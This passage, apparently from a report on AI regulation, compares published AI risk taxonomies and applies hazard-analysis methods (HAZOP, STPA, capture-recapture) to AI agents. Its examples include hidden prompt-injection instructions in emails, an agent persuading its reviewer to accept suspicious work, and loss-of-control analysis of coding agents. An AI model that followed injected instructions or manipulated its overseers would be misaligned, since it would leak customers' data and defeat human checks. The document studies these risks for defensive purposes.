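However, a driving licence covers only driving. Performing surgery and flying an airliner require separate qualifications. Most of what people do requires no licence at all, and the law deals with it through general duties and penalties. The comparison therefore supports licensing AI for particular dangerous tasks, much as *CRAB-H* proposes for healthcare, more than it supports one licence for everything a model can do.

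The examiner also knows a lot about how people behave. A candidate who stops for a pedestrian during the test will almost certainly stop for one carrying a ladder. The candidate also has reasons to drive carefully when nobody is assessing her, since she could be injured or lose her licence. Many people drive worse after passing, but examiners know roughly how, and the police know what to look for. Evaluators have much less basis for predicting how a language model will behave in situations unlike its tests.

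A mistake in licensing a model could also affect far more people than a mistake in licensing a driver. An examiner who passes a bad driver puts one more bad driver on the road, but if a regulator approves a model with a serious flaw, every copy has that flaw, and millions of people may be using them.

In some ways, models are easier to examine than people. Testers can give the same model 100,000 tests, including simulated emergencies that would be too dangerous for a human candidate, and can reset it to the same state before each one. This much testing could partly make up for how little anyone knows about how models generalize, but only for the activities that the testers thought to include.

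## Published lists of AI risks and how far they agree

Nobody can list everything that people will do with a general-purpose model, but many organizations have published lists of what might go wrong. A regulator could start from one of these when writing its own list of hazards. If separate groups had arrived at the same hazards, their agreement would also be some evidence that the list is complete. Two inspectors who find the same faults in an aircraft have probably missed fewer than two who find different ones.

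### How researchers build a risk taxonomy

A *risk taxonomy* is a published classification of the harms AI may cause, or of their causes. To build one, researchers collect descriptions of risks, group similar ones and define each group. They then test the categories on more examples and revise any that do not fit.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li et al., 2025) compares the methods earlier authors used. These included reviewing academic literature, analysing government and company policies, annotating reports of real incidents, interviewing experts and running workshops. Each source leaves something out. Policies cover only what somebody has already decided to restrict, and incident reports cover only what has already happened. Experts can describe harms that have not happened yet, but these predictions are hard to check.

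Taxonomies also differ in what they classify. Suppose an airline's language model leaves a crack out of a maintenance summary. The mechanic trusts the summary, and the part later fails and injures a passenger. A taxonomy of causes would classify this accident as an unintentional error by an AI system after deployment, a taxonomy of harms as a physical injury, and a taxonomy of affected parties as harm to a passenger. A list of dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking, might have no entry for it, because the harm came from an ability the model lacked. Two lists can therefore look different and still cover the same hazard.

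### The AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to combine these lists. The researchers, mostly at MIT and the University of Queensland, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them into two taxonomies of their own.

In April 2024, they searched a large database of academic papers and seven preprint collections, and also followed references and asked experts. This gave them 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with software that learned from their decisions and showed them the most promising records first. They stopped once several conditions were met, including 50 irrelevant records in a row, which left 9,343 records unscreened. One of four papers they already knew to be important had not appeared by then. They switched to a different learning method, which put the missing paper among the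 first two records.

The main search found only 21 of the 43 documents in the first version. Another 13 came from references and citations, and experts suggested the other nine. Since then, the team has considered 122 recommendations and added 31 documents. It accepts only English-language classifications that apply across industries and locations, so a list of risks specific to hospitals or airlines would not qualify.

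The team built each taxonomy by sorting the collected risks into an existing one and changing the categories when risks did not fit. The *causal taxonomy*, based on a 2016 classification by Roman Yampolskiy, sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether they arise before or after deployment. In the documents, AI systems cause 42% of the risks and humans cause 38%, while the rest are unclear or involve both. The documents describe 62% of the risks as arising after deployment and only 13% as arising before it. A regulator that approves models before release would therefore have to predict most of these risks from tests.

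The *domain taxonomy* classifies hazards and harms. It started from the six areas in a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. Many of the risks that did not fit those areas concerned failures of AI systems, attacks on their security, or competition between developers. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Documents that include it | Most common subdomain |
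|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 70% | Unfair discrimination (63%) |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 67% | Loss of privacy (56%) |
| Misinformation | 2 | 47% | False or misleading information (37%) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 73% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%) |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 52% | Loss of human agency (34%) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 77% | Inequality and worse jobs (44%) |
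| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 78% | Lack of capability or robustness (56%) |

There is considerable agreement about the domains of risk but much less about the subdomains within them. Each document covers between one and 20 of the 24 subdomains, with an average of about eight, and no subdomain appears in more than 63% of the documents. AI system safety is the most common domain, but only 49% of the documents include the risk that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones. Five documents (7%) include risks from interactions between several AI systems, and two (3%) include the welfare of AI systems. These percentages exclude two documents that contained no risks the team could classify.

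The figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper and still appear to be current. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs the repository, and its index of pages lists the latest update as December 2025. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) also gives the number of frameworks as 74.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews and document how they addressed each one. This would resemble an aircraft compliance checklist, but its rows would be topics, such as "lack of capability or robustness", with no pass mark. The repository also doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact.

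### Lists from policies and incidents

A regulator might prefer a list of what governments and companies already want to prevent, such as *AIR 2024*, by Zeng and colleagues. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), it draws on regulations in the United States, the European Union and China, and on the policies of 16 leading AI developers. With 314 types of risk, it is far more detailed than the repository's list of 24 subdomains.

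But a list with many entries can still miss whole areas of risk. Slattery and colleagues coded AIR 2024 as covering only 11 of the 24 subdomains, and none in the domain of AI system safety. This may be because many company policies list what customers must not do with a model. Such a policy can have dozens of entries on forbidden content and none on the risk that the model is unreliable.

Incident databases start from events instead. Golpayegani and colleagues describe several. AIAAIC, an open repository, contains more than 2,200 media-reported incidents, and a related taxonomy divides harms into nine categories and 69 subcategories. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes tangible harms from intangible ones, and harms that occurred from those that could reasonably have occurred. A third taxonomy, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, classifies incidents by the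 system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical cause of the failure.

Two recent lists show how much the choice of incidents affects which risks are listed. Li and colleagues analysed 499 public reports about generative AI, classifying the harm, how it occurred and who experienced it. Researchers at MITRE, a US non-profit organization, used 135 incidents involving chatbots. Slattery and colleagues coded the risks in the first list under 15 subdomains and those in the MITRE list under six. They classified no risk in either list as an AI system pursuing its own goals or as a failure of several systems interacting.

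These risks may still be important, because an incident list can only include a harm after somebody has noticed and reported it. Someone whose job application is rejected by a biased system may never find out why, so even a common harm can be missing. US aircraft manufacturers must report certain failures to the FAA, but the AI databases depend heavily on news coverage. The databases also differ in what they count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that some definitions of an AI incident include potential harm that never happened, while others exclude it.

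### Two short lists compared

Shorter lists are easier to compare item by item. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of generative AI risks in 2024, with suggested actions for managing them. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, has hazard categories for testing chat systems. The repository lists the 2025 version of these categories under Ghosh, the first author.

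Slattery and colleagues do not compare the NIST and MLCommons lists directly, so the count below is new and uses their coding. Two lists agree on a subdomain if the coders placed at least one risk from each list in it. The table contains every subdomain that either NIST or MLCommons covers, with AIR 2024 for comparison.

| Subdomain | NIST | MLCommons | AIR 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | Yes | No | Yes |
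| Toxic content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False or misleading information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Devaluation of human effort, including copying of creative work | Yes | Yes | No |
| Environmental harm | Yes | No | No |
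| Lack of transparency | Yes | No | No |

NIST covers ten of the 24 subdomains and MLCommons covers six, all of which are also on NIST's list. Two random sets of these sizes would share only two or three subdomains on average. AIR 2024 shares six subdomains with NIST and four with MLCommons. It also covers five that neither of them covers, including fraud, security attacks on AI systems and competition between developers. None of the three lists covers the remaining nine.

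The overlap depends on the matching rule, which is loose. Two lists count as agreeing about privacy even if one means that a model might reveal its training data and the other means government surveillance. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), written for the AI auditing company Eticas, uses a finer rule. It compares one risk, the leaking of personal information, with seven other frameworks. All seven seem to agree on this risk, but only four match exactly, including AIR 2024 and MIT's taxonomy. The match with NIST is only "close", and the match with the EU's AI Act is "narrow".

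The rule can also hide agreement between lists. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, even if it belongs in several. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under either misinformation or misuse. If they filed one list's entry under misinformation and another's under misuse, the lists would appear to disagree about a risk that both contain.

### Scope, detail and values

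Many of the differences between lists are differences of scope. MLCommons tests what a chat system says, and a system's answers don't show how much electricity a data centre uses. MLCommons might agree that environmental harm matters but expect somebody else to deal with it. Scope can be difficult to determine, though, because 27 of the 74 documents in the repository don't define the kind of AI they cover.

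The lists also differ in their level of detail. Eticas divides AI risks into 70 subcategories, MIT into 24 and AIR 2024 into 314. A developer writing requirements would need the detail, because a category like "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" covers both computer viruses and biological viruses, which need different tests. But a regulator comparing two countries' policies could easily lose track of the important differences among 314 types.

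Differences in values are harder to settle. Whether to list AI welfare as a risk depends partly on whether an AI system could ever have experiences that matter morally, which a developer can't resolve by testing its product more thoroughly. MIT's definition of toxic content includes profanity, pornography and inflammatory political speech. Some people would consider all three harmful, while others would object more strongly to a model that refused to produce them.

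A regulator would need to respond differently in each case. If a hazard is missing because it falls outside a list's scope, the regulator can look for another list that covers it. If a category is too broad, experts can divide it. But if people disagree about whether something is a harm, someone with authority must decide before engineers can write a requirement. This problem is much smaller in aviation because nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad.

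### Would two people classify an incident in the same way?

A shared list is less useful if two people put the same event in different categories. The missing crack could reasonably go under at least three of MIT's subdomains, because the summary was misleading, the mechanic relied on it too much, and the model was not reliable enough for the job. A database that recorded only one of these problems might make the other two seem rarer than they are.

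Researchers often measure agreement between coders with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p* is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two coders agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8.

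Two studies report high agreement in classifying AI incidents. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers classified 156 failures of AI services by four technical causes, after refining their rulebook on a pilot sample. When the researchers had 31 incidents labelled again, the labels agreed in about 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.89. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta separately classified 20 incidents involving measurement failures and agreed on every one.

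The coders agreed on all 20 incidents, but this is limited evidence because the sample is small. If their true rate of agreement were only 86%, they would still agree on all 20 randomly chosen incidents about 5% of the time. The engineer also found some incidents ambiguous, such as those in which a model had invented legal citations. These could be classified by cause (the model's error) or by consequence (legal liability), and both coders happened to choose consequence.

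We can't learn much from either result about a general taxonomy of AI harms, because both studies used a few categories designed for a specific kind of failure. Slattery and colleagues haven't formally tested whether other people would use their taxonomies consistently. A single reviewer classified each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant. In a trial, their two screeners agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 articles, but the trial didn't involve classifying risks.

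The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, hosts several taxonomies because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Other projects have automated the classification. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a language model to classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This makes the labels more consistent, but they can still be wrong if the model repeats a mistake.

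### Are the lists converging?

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives how many frameworks and roughly how many risk categories each version added. The table's last column averages the coverage that Slattery and colleagues report for the added documents, again excluding the two without classifiable risks.

| Version | Frameworks added | Risk categories added | Average subdomains per added framework |
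|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | About 770 | 7.8 |
| December 2024 | 13 | About 300 | 9.2 |
| April 2025 | 9 | About 600 | 10.8 |
| December 2025 | 9 | About 200 | 7.9 |

The average rose twice and then fell back almost to where it started. We would expect it to keep rising if authors were converging on one comprehensive list. With only nine documents in each of the last two updates, a few unusual ones can move the average a lot. The April 2025 group includes both the broadest document in the repository, with 20 subdomains, and one that covers only interactions between AI systems.

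The most thorough lists of AI risks have become more complete. In August 2024, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced that even the most thorough framework left out about 30% of the risks. The broadest framework now leaves out four of the 24 subdomains, or about 17%.

The categories have also been fairly stable. The repository has more than doubled its number of entries since the first version but has gained only one subdomain. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that MIT added this subdomain, which covers risks from multiple AI systems, in the April 2025 update. The first version may therefore have already found nearly all the main kinds of risk.

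Another explanation is that the subdomains are broad enough to cover almost any risk. The December 2024 update included a framework on harm to animals, which distinguishes intentional harms, unintentional harms and benefits that animals miss out on. The coders put all of it under environmental harm, a subdomain whose definition mentions data centres and carbon footprints but not animals. A new kind of risk can therefore enter the repository without changing the taxonomy.

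The 24 subdomains also come from the same documents they are used to assess, so a document could cover all 24 and still miss some risks. When MIT added the new subdomain, the coverage of one unchanged framework fell from 70% (16 of 23) to 67% (16 of 24). If researchers identify another kind of risk, every list that lacks it will look less complete.

Even strong agreement between the lists would be weak evidence that they are complete if their authors had copied one another. Suppose each of ten lists has a 30% chance of missing a particular hazard. If the authors work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million (0.3¹⁰). If nine of them copy the first list, the chance is still 30%. An aircraft's backup brakes need to be independent of the main brakes for the same reason, so that a single fault doesn't disable both.

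The AI lists are not independent. The repository counts three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, as separate documents, and it used the 2022 one as the starting point for its own domains. It also counts both the interim and the final version of the first *International AI Safety Report*, which each cover 11 subdomains and share ten of them. A collection can reasonably include successive versions, but they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

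Other projects are now adopting MIT's categories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that MIT's own AI Incident Tracker uses them. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from news reports, classifies events by MIT's domains and causes and by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Its version of the causal taxonomy has only eight combinations because it leaves out the "other" answers that Slattery and colleagues needed for 20% to 30% of risks on each question. Shared categories make databases easier to compare, but an unfamiliar kind of harm may be sorted into the closest category without anyone noticing that it is new.

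A regulator could get better evidence by asking several teams to list the hazards of the same AI system without consulting one another or the published taxonomies. If each team found many hazards that the others had missed, there would probably be more that none of them had found.

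## Finding hazards without a complete list of functions

Asking several teams to list an AI system's hazards is useful only if each team has a good way to search for them. Published taxonomies can remind a team of risks that others have already named. To find new ones, safety engineers use methods that work from a description of the system. Functional hazard assessment, the method used for aircraft, starts from a list of functions. General-purpose AI has no such list, so the methods below start from other information.

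| Method | What analysts need first | How they search |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | A diagram of the system's flows, and what each flow should do | Apply words such as "no" and "more" to each flow |
| STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) | The losses to prevent, and a diagram of who or what controls what | Ask how each command could become unsafe |
| ISO 21448, a standard for cars | The intended function and the conditions of use | Look for situations that the design can't handle |

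### Guide words

Engineers developed HAZOP for chemical plants in the early 1970s. A team combines a part of the plant with one of its properties and a *guide word*. In the example from *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), the part is a valve, the property is flow and the guide words are "too much". The team then discusses what could cause too much flow and what would happen next.

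The same procedure works on an AI agent with a plain task. Suppose a company uses an agent to manage its email. The agent reads incoming messages, replies to customers and files the correspondence. One flow is the reply from the agent to a customer, and the guide words suggest several ways it could go wrong:

- *No*: a customer reports a dangerous fault and gets no reply.
- *More*: the reply goes to 500 customers, not one.
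- *As well as*: the reply includes another customer's invoice.
- *Part of*: the reply explains how to use a product but omits the safety warning.
- *Other than*: the reply goes to a different person with the same name.
- *Early*: the agent confirms a refund before anyone has approved it.

Nobody on the team needs to have seen any of these happen. But the number of combinations grows quickly. With 30 flows, four properties per flow and eight guide words, the team would have 960 deviations to discuss. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) also warns that the results depend heavily on the analysts and may be questionable if the study's scope is too broad or poorly defined.

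A more basic limitation is that HAZOP looks for deviations from what the designers intended. If a chat assistant writes malicious software at a user's request, it has followed instructions, so the team might not see a deviation. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts the method to systems with learned components, but each element in its diagrams represents an operational function, so the analysts still need to know the functions. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that write software inside the companies that develop them. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, they decided against HAZOP because they thought it assumed a clear design intent and was poorly suited to adversarial behaviour.

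### Starting from losses

STPA starts with what people want to avoid. It is based on an accident model that Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon explain in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). In this model, accidents result from inadequate control of a system, which can happen even if every component works as designed. Analysts follow four steps:

1. They choose the losses to prevent and identify the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is specifically a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
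2. They draw a *control structure*, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a program.
3. For each command, they ask whether it could cause a hazard by being absent, by being present, by coming at the wrong time or by lasting for the wrong length of time. These are *unsafe control actions*.
4. They work out why each unsafe control action might occur, and write requirements to prevent it.

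For the email agent, one loss is that a customer's confidential documents reach someone who has no right to see them. The hazard is that an email containing those documents goes to an address outside the company that nobody has checked.

A small control structure has an employee, the agent and the mail server. The employee gives the agent its tasks and approves or rejects the emails held for her approval. The agent can tell the server to send, file, delete or hold a message. The server carries out these commands and sends the agent new messages and delivery reports.

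The command to hold an email can be unsafe in all four ways.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Absent | The agent doesn't hold an email that would send a customer's contract to a new address |
| Present | The agent holds hundreds of harmless emails, so the employee starts approving them without reading them |
| Wrong time | The agent holds the email after the server has already sent it to some of the recipients |
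| Wrong duration | The agent ends the hold after an hour, although the employee hasn't answered |

The team then looks for causes. Carlucci and colleagues use a version of STPA that divides them into four kinds. For the missing hold, the agent might have correct information but decide badly, perhaps because it was told to answer every customer within ten minutes. It might have false information, such as a hidden instruction in a message claiming that the employee has already approved the email. It might issue the hold correctly, but a software fault might lose the command. Or the server might receive the command, but an old forwarding rule sends the message anyway.

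From this analysis, the team could derive the requirement that *the mail server must not send a customer's documents to any address outside that customer's record until an employee has approved that particular email*. This addresses the cases where the agent fails to hold an email, holds it too late or releases it too early, because the server no longer relies on the agent to hold anything. It may also reduce the number of harmless emails the employee has to check. Testers could try to send 1,000 emails that need approval, some with hidden instructions to the agent, and require that none leave without it.

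Like the steel enclosure around the 787's battery, the requirement also protects against causes nobody has thought of. But it doesn't cover every route to the loss. The agent could copy the contents of a contract into the text of an email, and the server might not recognize them. An attacker could also take over a customer's account, making the address on record the wrong one. The team would have to look for such routes in another round of analysis.

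*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted form of STPA to a similar agent, which resolves conflicts in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. In one example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why. Each tool works correctly, but using them together reveals private medical information.

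Doshi and colleagues derived two requirements for an agent with a single task. Its notifications must leave out private information unless the user authorizes it, and when the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify everyone else attending. They turned these requirements into precise rules about the order of tool calls and where data may go. A program that searched a formal model of the system quickly found leaks when the rules were absent, but found no violation in any sequence of steps up to a set length once they were added. This is strong evidence about the model of the system, but a real agent would also need correctly labeled private data and software that enforces the rules. They chose a single-task agent because they consider it difficult to write precise safety requirements for general-purpose ones.

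I think STPA works fairly well on agents because an agent's list of commands can be short even when its list of possible tasks is endless. The email agent may discuss anything with customers, but it can only send, file, delete or hold a message. This advantage disappears when one command can do almost anything. Carlucci and colleagues' coding agent can "execute shell commands", which are direct instructions to a computer's operating system. Their table lists only two unsafe control actions for this command: failing to run commands that the task needs and running ones that go beyond it. These entries are correct, but they cover everything from deleting a file to attacking another company. For a chat assistant without tools, "write an answer" would be just as broad.

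### What analysts have found in AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses an AI agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company. It lists six losses and 18 hazards, and examines in detail the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. Some of the causes are organizational. For example, managers might delay shutting the agent down to finish an important project, or the agent might persuade the person checking its work to accept something suspicious.

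Mylius compared the results with an existing sketch of a safety argument for the same scenario and found several factors that the sketch had not addressed explicitly. This is only weak evidence that STPA finds more than other methods, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also assumed that a threat model had already supplied the 18 hazards. The study therefore shows more about how STPA can find causes of known hazards than about how it can find hazards missing from the list.

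Carlucci and colleagues used public documents from AI companies to define six losses and eight hazards for their coding agent. Their control structure had three controllers (a software engineer, a safety team and the agent) and seven control actions, and they identified 22 ways these actions could be unsafe. For example, the safety team might stop the agent only after it has produced something harmful. A language model then drafted about 250 scenarios that could lead to these unsafe actions, and a second copy of the model grouped the scenarios into 35 general types.

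The same researchers applied the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which looks at how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. In one of the four patterns it produced, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before its code, then checks whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. Nothing has failed, and even a careful reviewer could do this. The researchers argue that tests of the model alone would not reveal such problems. This seems right, because the problems concern people and procedures. But the researchers had no operational data to confirm that any of their scenarios occur.

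Some evidence comes from working systems. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognized hazards in both. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. If they had known earlier about the defects they found, they could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would have been worth the work, although it is easier to see in hindsight which defects mattered.

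Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin doser and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams and found that one component can have different roles. For instance, if a hospital requires doctors to follow the infection alarm, software meant to advise them effectively controls their decisions. They also added a kind of cause that STPA doesn't usually cover, in which a system's abilities change faster than its safeguards.

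The image generators were the closest of the three to general-purpose AI. Rismani and colleagues found that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for deciding which hazards anyone could control, so they narrowed it to producing and publishing a particular output, such as a storyboard. Starting from losses had let the analysts put off asking what people would use the system for, but they still needed an answer before they could finish.

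These methods also leave a lot to judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards. In healthcare, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) note in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* that some hazard analysis methods have had low reliability. Using a language model to draft scenarios makes the work faster but adds another source of error. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that such a tool is relevant to safety, and applies STPA to the tool as well.

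### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 deals with cars that behave as designed in situations where the design isn't good enough. For example, an automatic braking system might have no faults and still fail to recognize a pedestrian behind a large umbrella. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain that engineers traditionally concentrated on failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. They think AI developers' tests of dangerous capabilities largely concern the same problem. A model does not have to malfunction to give someone accurate instructions for making a weapon.

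The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers know the scenario, and the car copes | Engineers know the scenario, and the car may cause harm |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered the scenario, but the car would cope | Nobody has considered the scenario, and the car may cause harm |

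Engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car can use the function. To find unknown ones, they can drive long distances on varied roads, generate random situations in a simulator and study reports from cars in service. They aim to shrink the unknown unsafe group until the remaining risk is acceptable.

The email company could do something similar. If it discovered that the agent misread handwritten letters, it could send those to an employee, then search old correspondence for other kinds of message the agent handles badly. This works because the company has decided what the agent is for. The developer of the underlying model would first have to define a range of scenarios and decide what counts as safe in each.

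### Estimating what nobody has found

To decide whether the unknown unsafe group is small enough, engineers need some idea of its size. They can sometimes estimate how many hazards nobody has found.

*Capture-recapture*, a method for counting wild animals, can also estimate how many hazards remain unfound. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose two teams separately analyse the email agent. Team A finds 30 hazards, Team B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Team B therefore found 60% of Team A's hazards. If it also found 60% of all the hazards, there are 40 in total (24 ÷ 0.6). Together the teams have found 36 different hazards (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain unfound.

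In general, the estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number of hazards both teams found. If they found none in common, the formula divides by zero, which happened when *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, applied it to two reviews. The estimate also depends on how people match the lists. If three of the 18 matches were really different hazards with similar names, the estimate would rise to 48, with nine still to find.

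The method assumes that the teams work independently, that the set of hazards stays the same, and that hazards don't differ greatly in how easy they are to find. The last assumption can fail badly even with honest, independent teams. Suppose there are 60 hazards, and each of two teams has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 obvious ones but only a 15% chance of finding each of 40 subtle ones. On average, each team finds 24 hazards, and about 17 of those are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 34. The teams have found 31 between them, so the estimate is that about three remain, when the true number is 29.

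Shared blind spots have the same effect. If both teams learned from the same handbook and it doesn't mention hidden instructions in emails, both may miss the hazards those instructions create. Their lists will still overlap heavily, so the estimate will look reassuring. This problem would be particularly serious if the two teams were copies of one language model.

The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is the number of types seen only once divided by the total number of incidents. Suppose the company records 400 incidents during a trial of its agent and sorts them into 35 types, 12 of which occurred only once. The estimate is then 12 ÷ 400, or 3%.

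We can see why by removing one incident at a time from the record and checking whether its type appears among the other 399. It doesn't for the 12 incidents whose types occurred only once, so those would have looked new. If the next incident comes from the same source as the first 400, its chance of being new should be roughly 12 in 400.

The 3% is the estimated probability that the next incident will be of a new type. It doesn't estimate how many types remain undiscovered or how severe they would be, and the company's worst incident could be among them. The estimate also depends on how incidents are categorized. If someone merged the 35 types into seven broad ones, each might contain several incidents, and the estimated chance of a new type would fall to zero without the agent becoming any safer.

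Both methods work best when the thing under study doesn't change. If the company replaces the agent's model, the new one may make different mistakes or have abilities the old one lacked. The 400 incidents would then describe a system the company no longer uses. Attackers cause a similar problem, because they try new methods when the old ones stop working. Like the incident databases, Good-Turing leaves out anything that nobody noticed. Applying it to Carlucci and colleagues' 250 machine-drafted scenarios would at best estimate how often the language model that drafted them would come up with something new, not how many hazards the agent has.

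Clean test results don't solve the problem for rare harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much a set of tests with no failures should change someone's beliefs. Kaur applied the calculation to eight sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### Keeping a record of the search

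A developer can use these methods to support the claim that it searched carefully, but not the claim that no serious hazards remain. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction for checklists of AI risks in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. Going through a list can make a team much less likely to overlook a risk, but can't guarantee that the team has found every one.

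A regulator could still set checkable requirements for the search itself. It could require two teams, at least one from outside the company, to work separately and cover every command the agent can give. The record would include the teams' diagrams, the hazards each team found before they compared lists, the reasons for dismissing any hazard, the version of the model, and the tools it could use. An auditor could check all of this, and a developer could cite it in a safety case.

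The record would also help after a change. If the email company later lets its agent pay invoices, engineers can see that nobody has analysed a payment command. They can add it to the control structure and ask the four questions about it before the agent makes its first payment. A new model with the same tools would add nothing to the control structure, but the teams might still need to repeat the whole search.

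## Turning a risk category into a requirement that a test can settle

A team searching for hazards may list something as broad as "privacy". Published taxonomies have many such entries, which can't be tested as written. For the company with the email agent, "privacy" could mean that the agent tells one customer another's address, that the underlying model repeats personal details from its training data, or that the company keeps old messages too long. Each problem needs different evidence, and the category doesn't specify who might cause it or how often it may happen.

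Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate a risk from its *mechanisms*, the concrete ways it can occur. For leaks of personal information, they distinguish *disclosure* (a system reveals details that somebody gave it during use), *memorization* (it repeats details from its training data) and contamination between customers. If the email company chooses disclosure, it can fill in the rest of the requirement. The figures here are illustrative.

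| What to specify | Choice for the email agent |
|---|---|
| System | The current version of the agent, with its model, instructions, filters and access to customer records |
| Users | People outside the company, including some who want another customer's details |
| Access conditions | Up to ten emails per attempt, with no access to the agent's instructions or the records |
| Measure | Share of attempts in which any reply contains another customer's address or phone number |
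| Pass mark | Below 1% |
| Confidence level | 95% |

By the same calculation as for the runway camera, testers could show that the agent meets this requirement by making 299 independent attempts without a leak (0.99²⁹⁹ is about 5%). But a much better agent, which leaks once in 1,000 attempts, would fail this test about a quarter of the time. If the testers make 473 attempts and allow one leak, the confidence level is the same and the better agent fails only about 8% of the time. They have to choose between these plans before testing starts, because if they add attempts until the result looks good, the test no longer gives 95% confidence.

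Whoever sets the pass mark decides how much harm to accept. If people make 10,000 such attempts a year, an agent that barely meets the requirement could leak almost 100 times. The number could be far higher if an attacker finds a wording that always works, because others can copy it.

### From a measurement to a grade

Access conditions can greatly change a test result. Galdon Clavell and colleagues took published figures for a 2023 version of GPT-4 from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark. The test put an email address into the model's input and measured how often the model revealed it. The rate was 0% when the input included no examples of a model revealing such information, 51% with one example, and 84% with three. A requirement that didn't specify what users could put into the input would allow a developer to report any of these rates.

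The Eticas method converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5, here 1, 4 and 5. The worst severity sets the overall grade, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade. Averaging the rates to 45% would have hidden how easily the model's protection failed. The thresholds also depend on the mechanism. Disclosure reaches severity 5 at a rate of 60%, but memorization reaches it at 30%, because people whose details were in the training data may not know they are at risk.

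This gives an auditor much of what a row in an aircraft's compliance checklist contains. It also shows where tests are missing. Contamination between customers, for example, is listed as a mechanism but has no test. But Galdon Clavell and colleagues have run the whole process on only some privacy and fairness risks, and they describe the thresholds as a first attempt. Eticas keeps the thresholds for most other risks private, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what a good grade means.

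### Benchmarks and laws as sources of requirements

*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) applies the same idea to a whole list, basing its tests on the 314 types of risk in AIR 2024. It first compares three earlier benchmarks with the list's 45 broader categories and finds that 21 appeared in at most one of them. Developers could have reported excellent scores on those benchmarks without testing much of what regulators and companies say they want to prevent.

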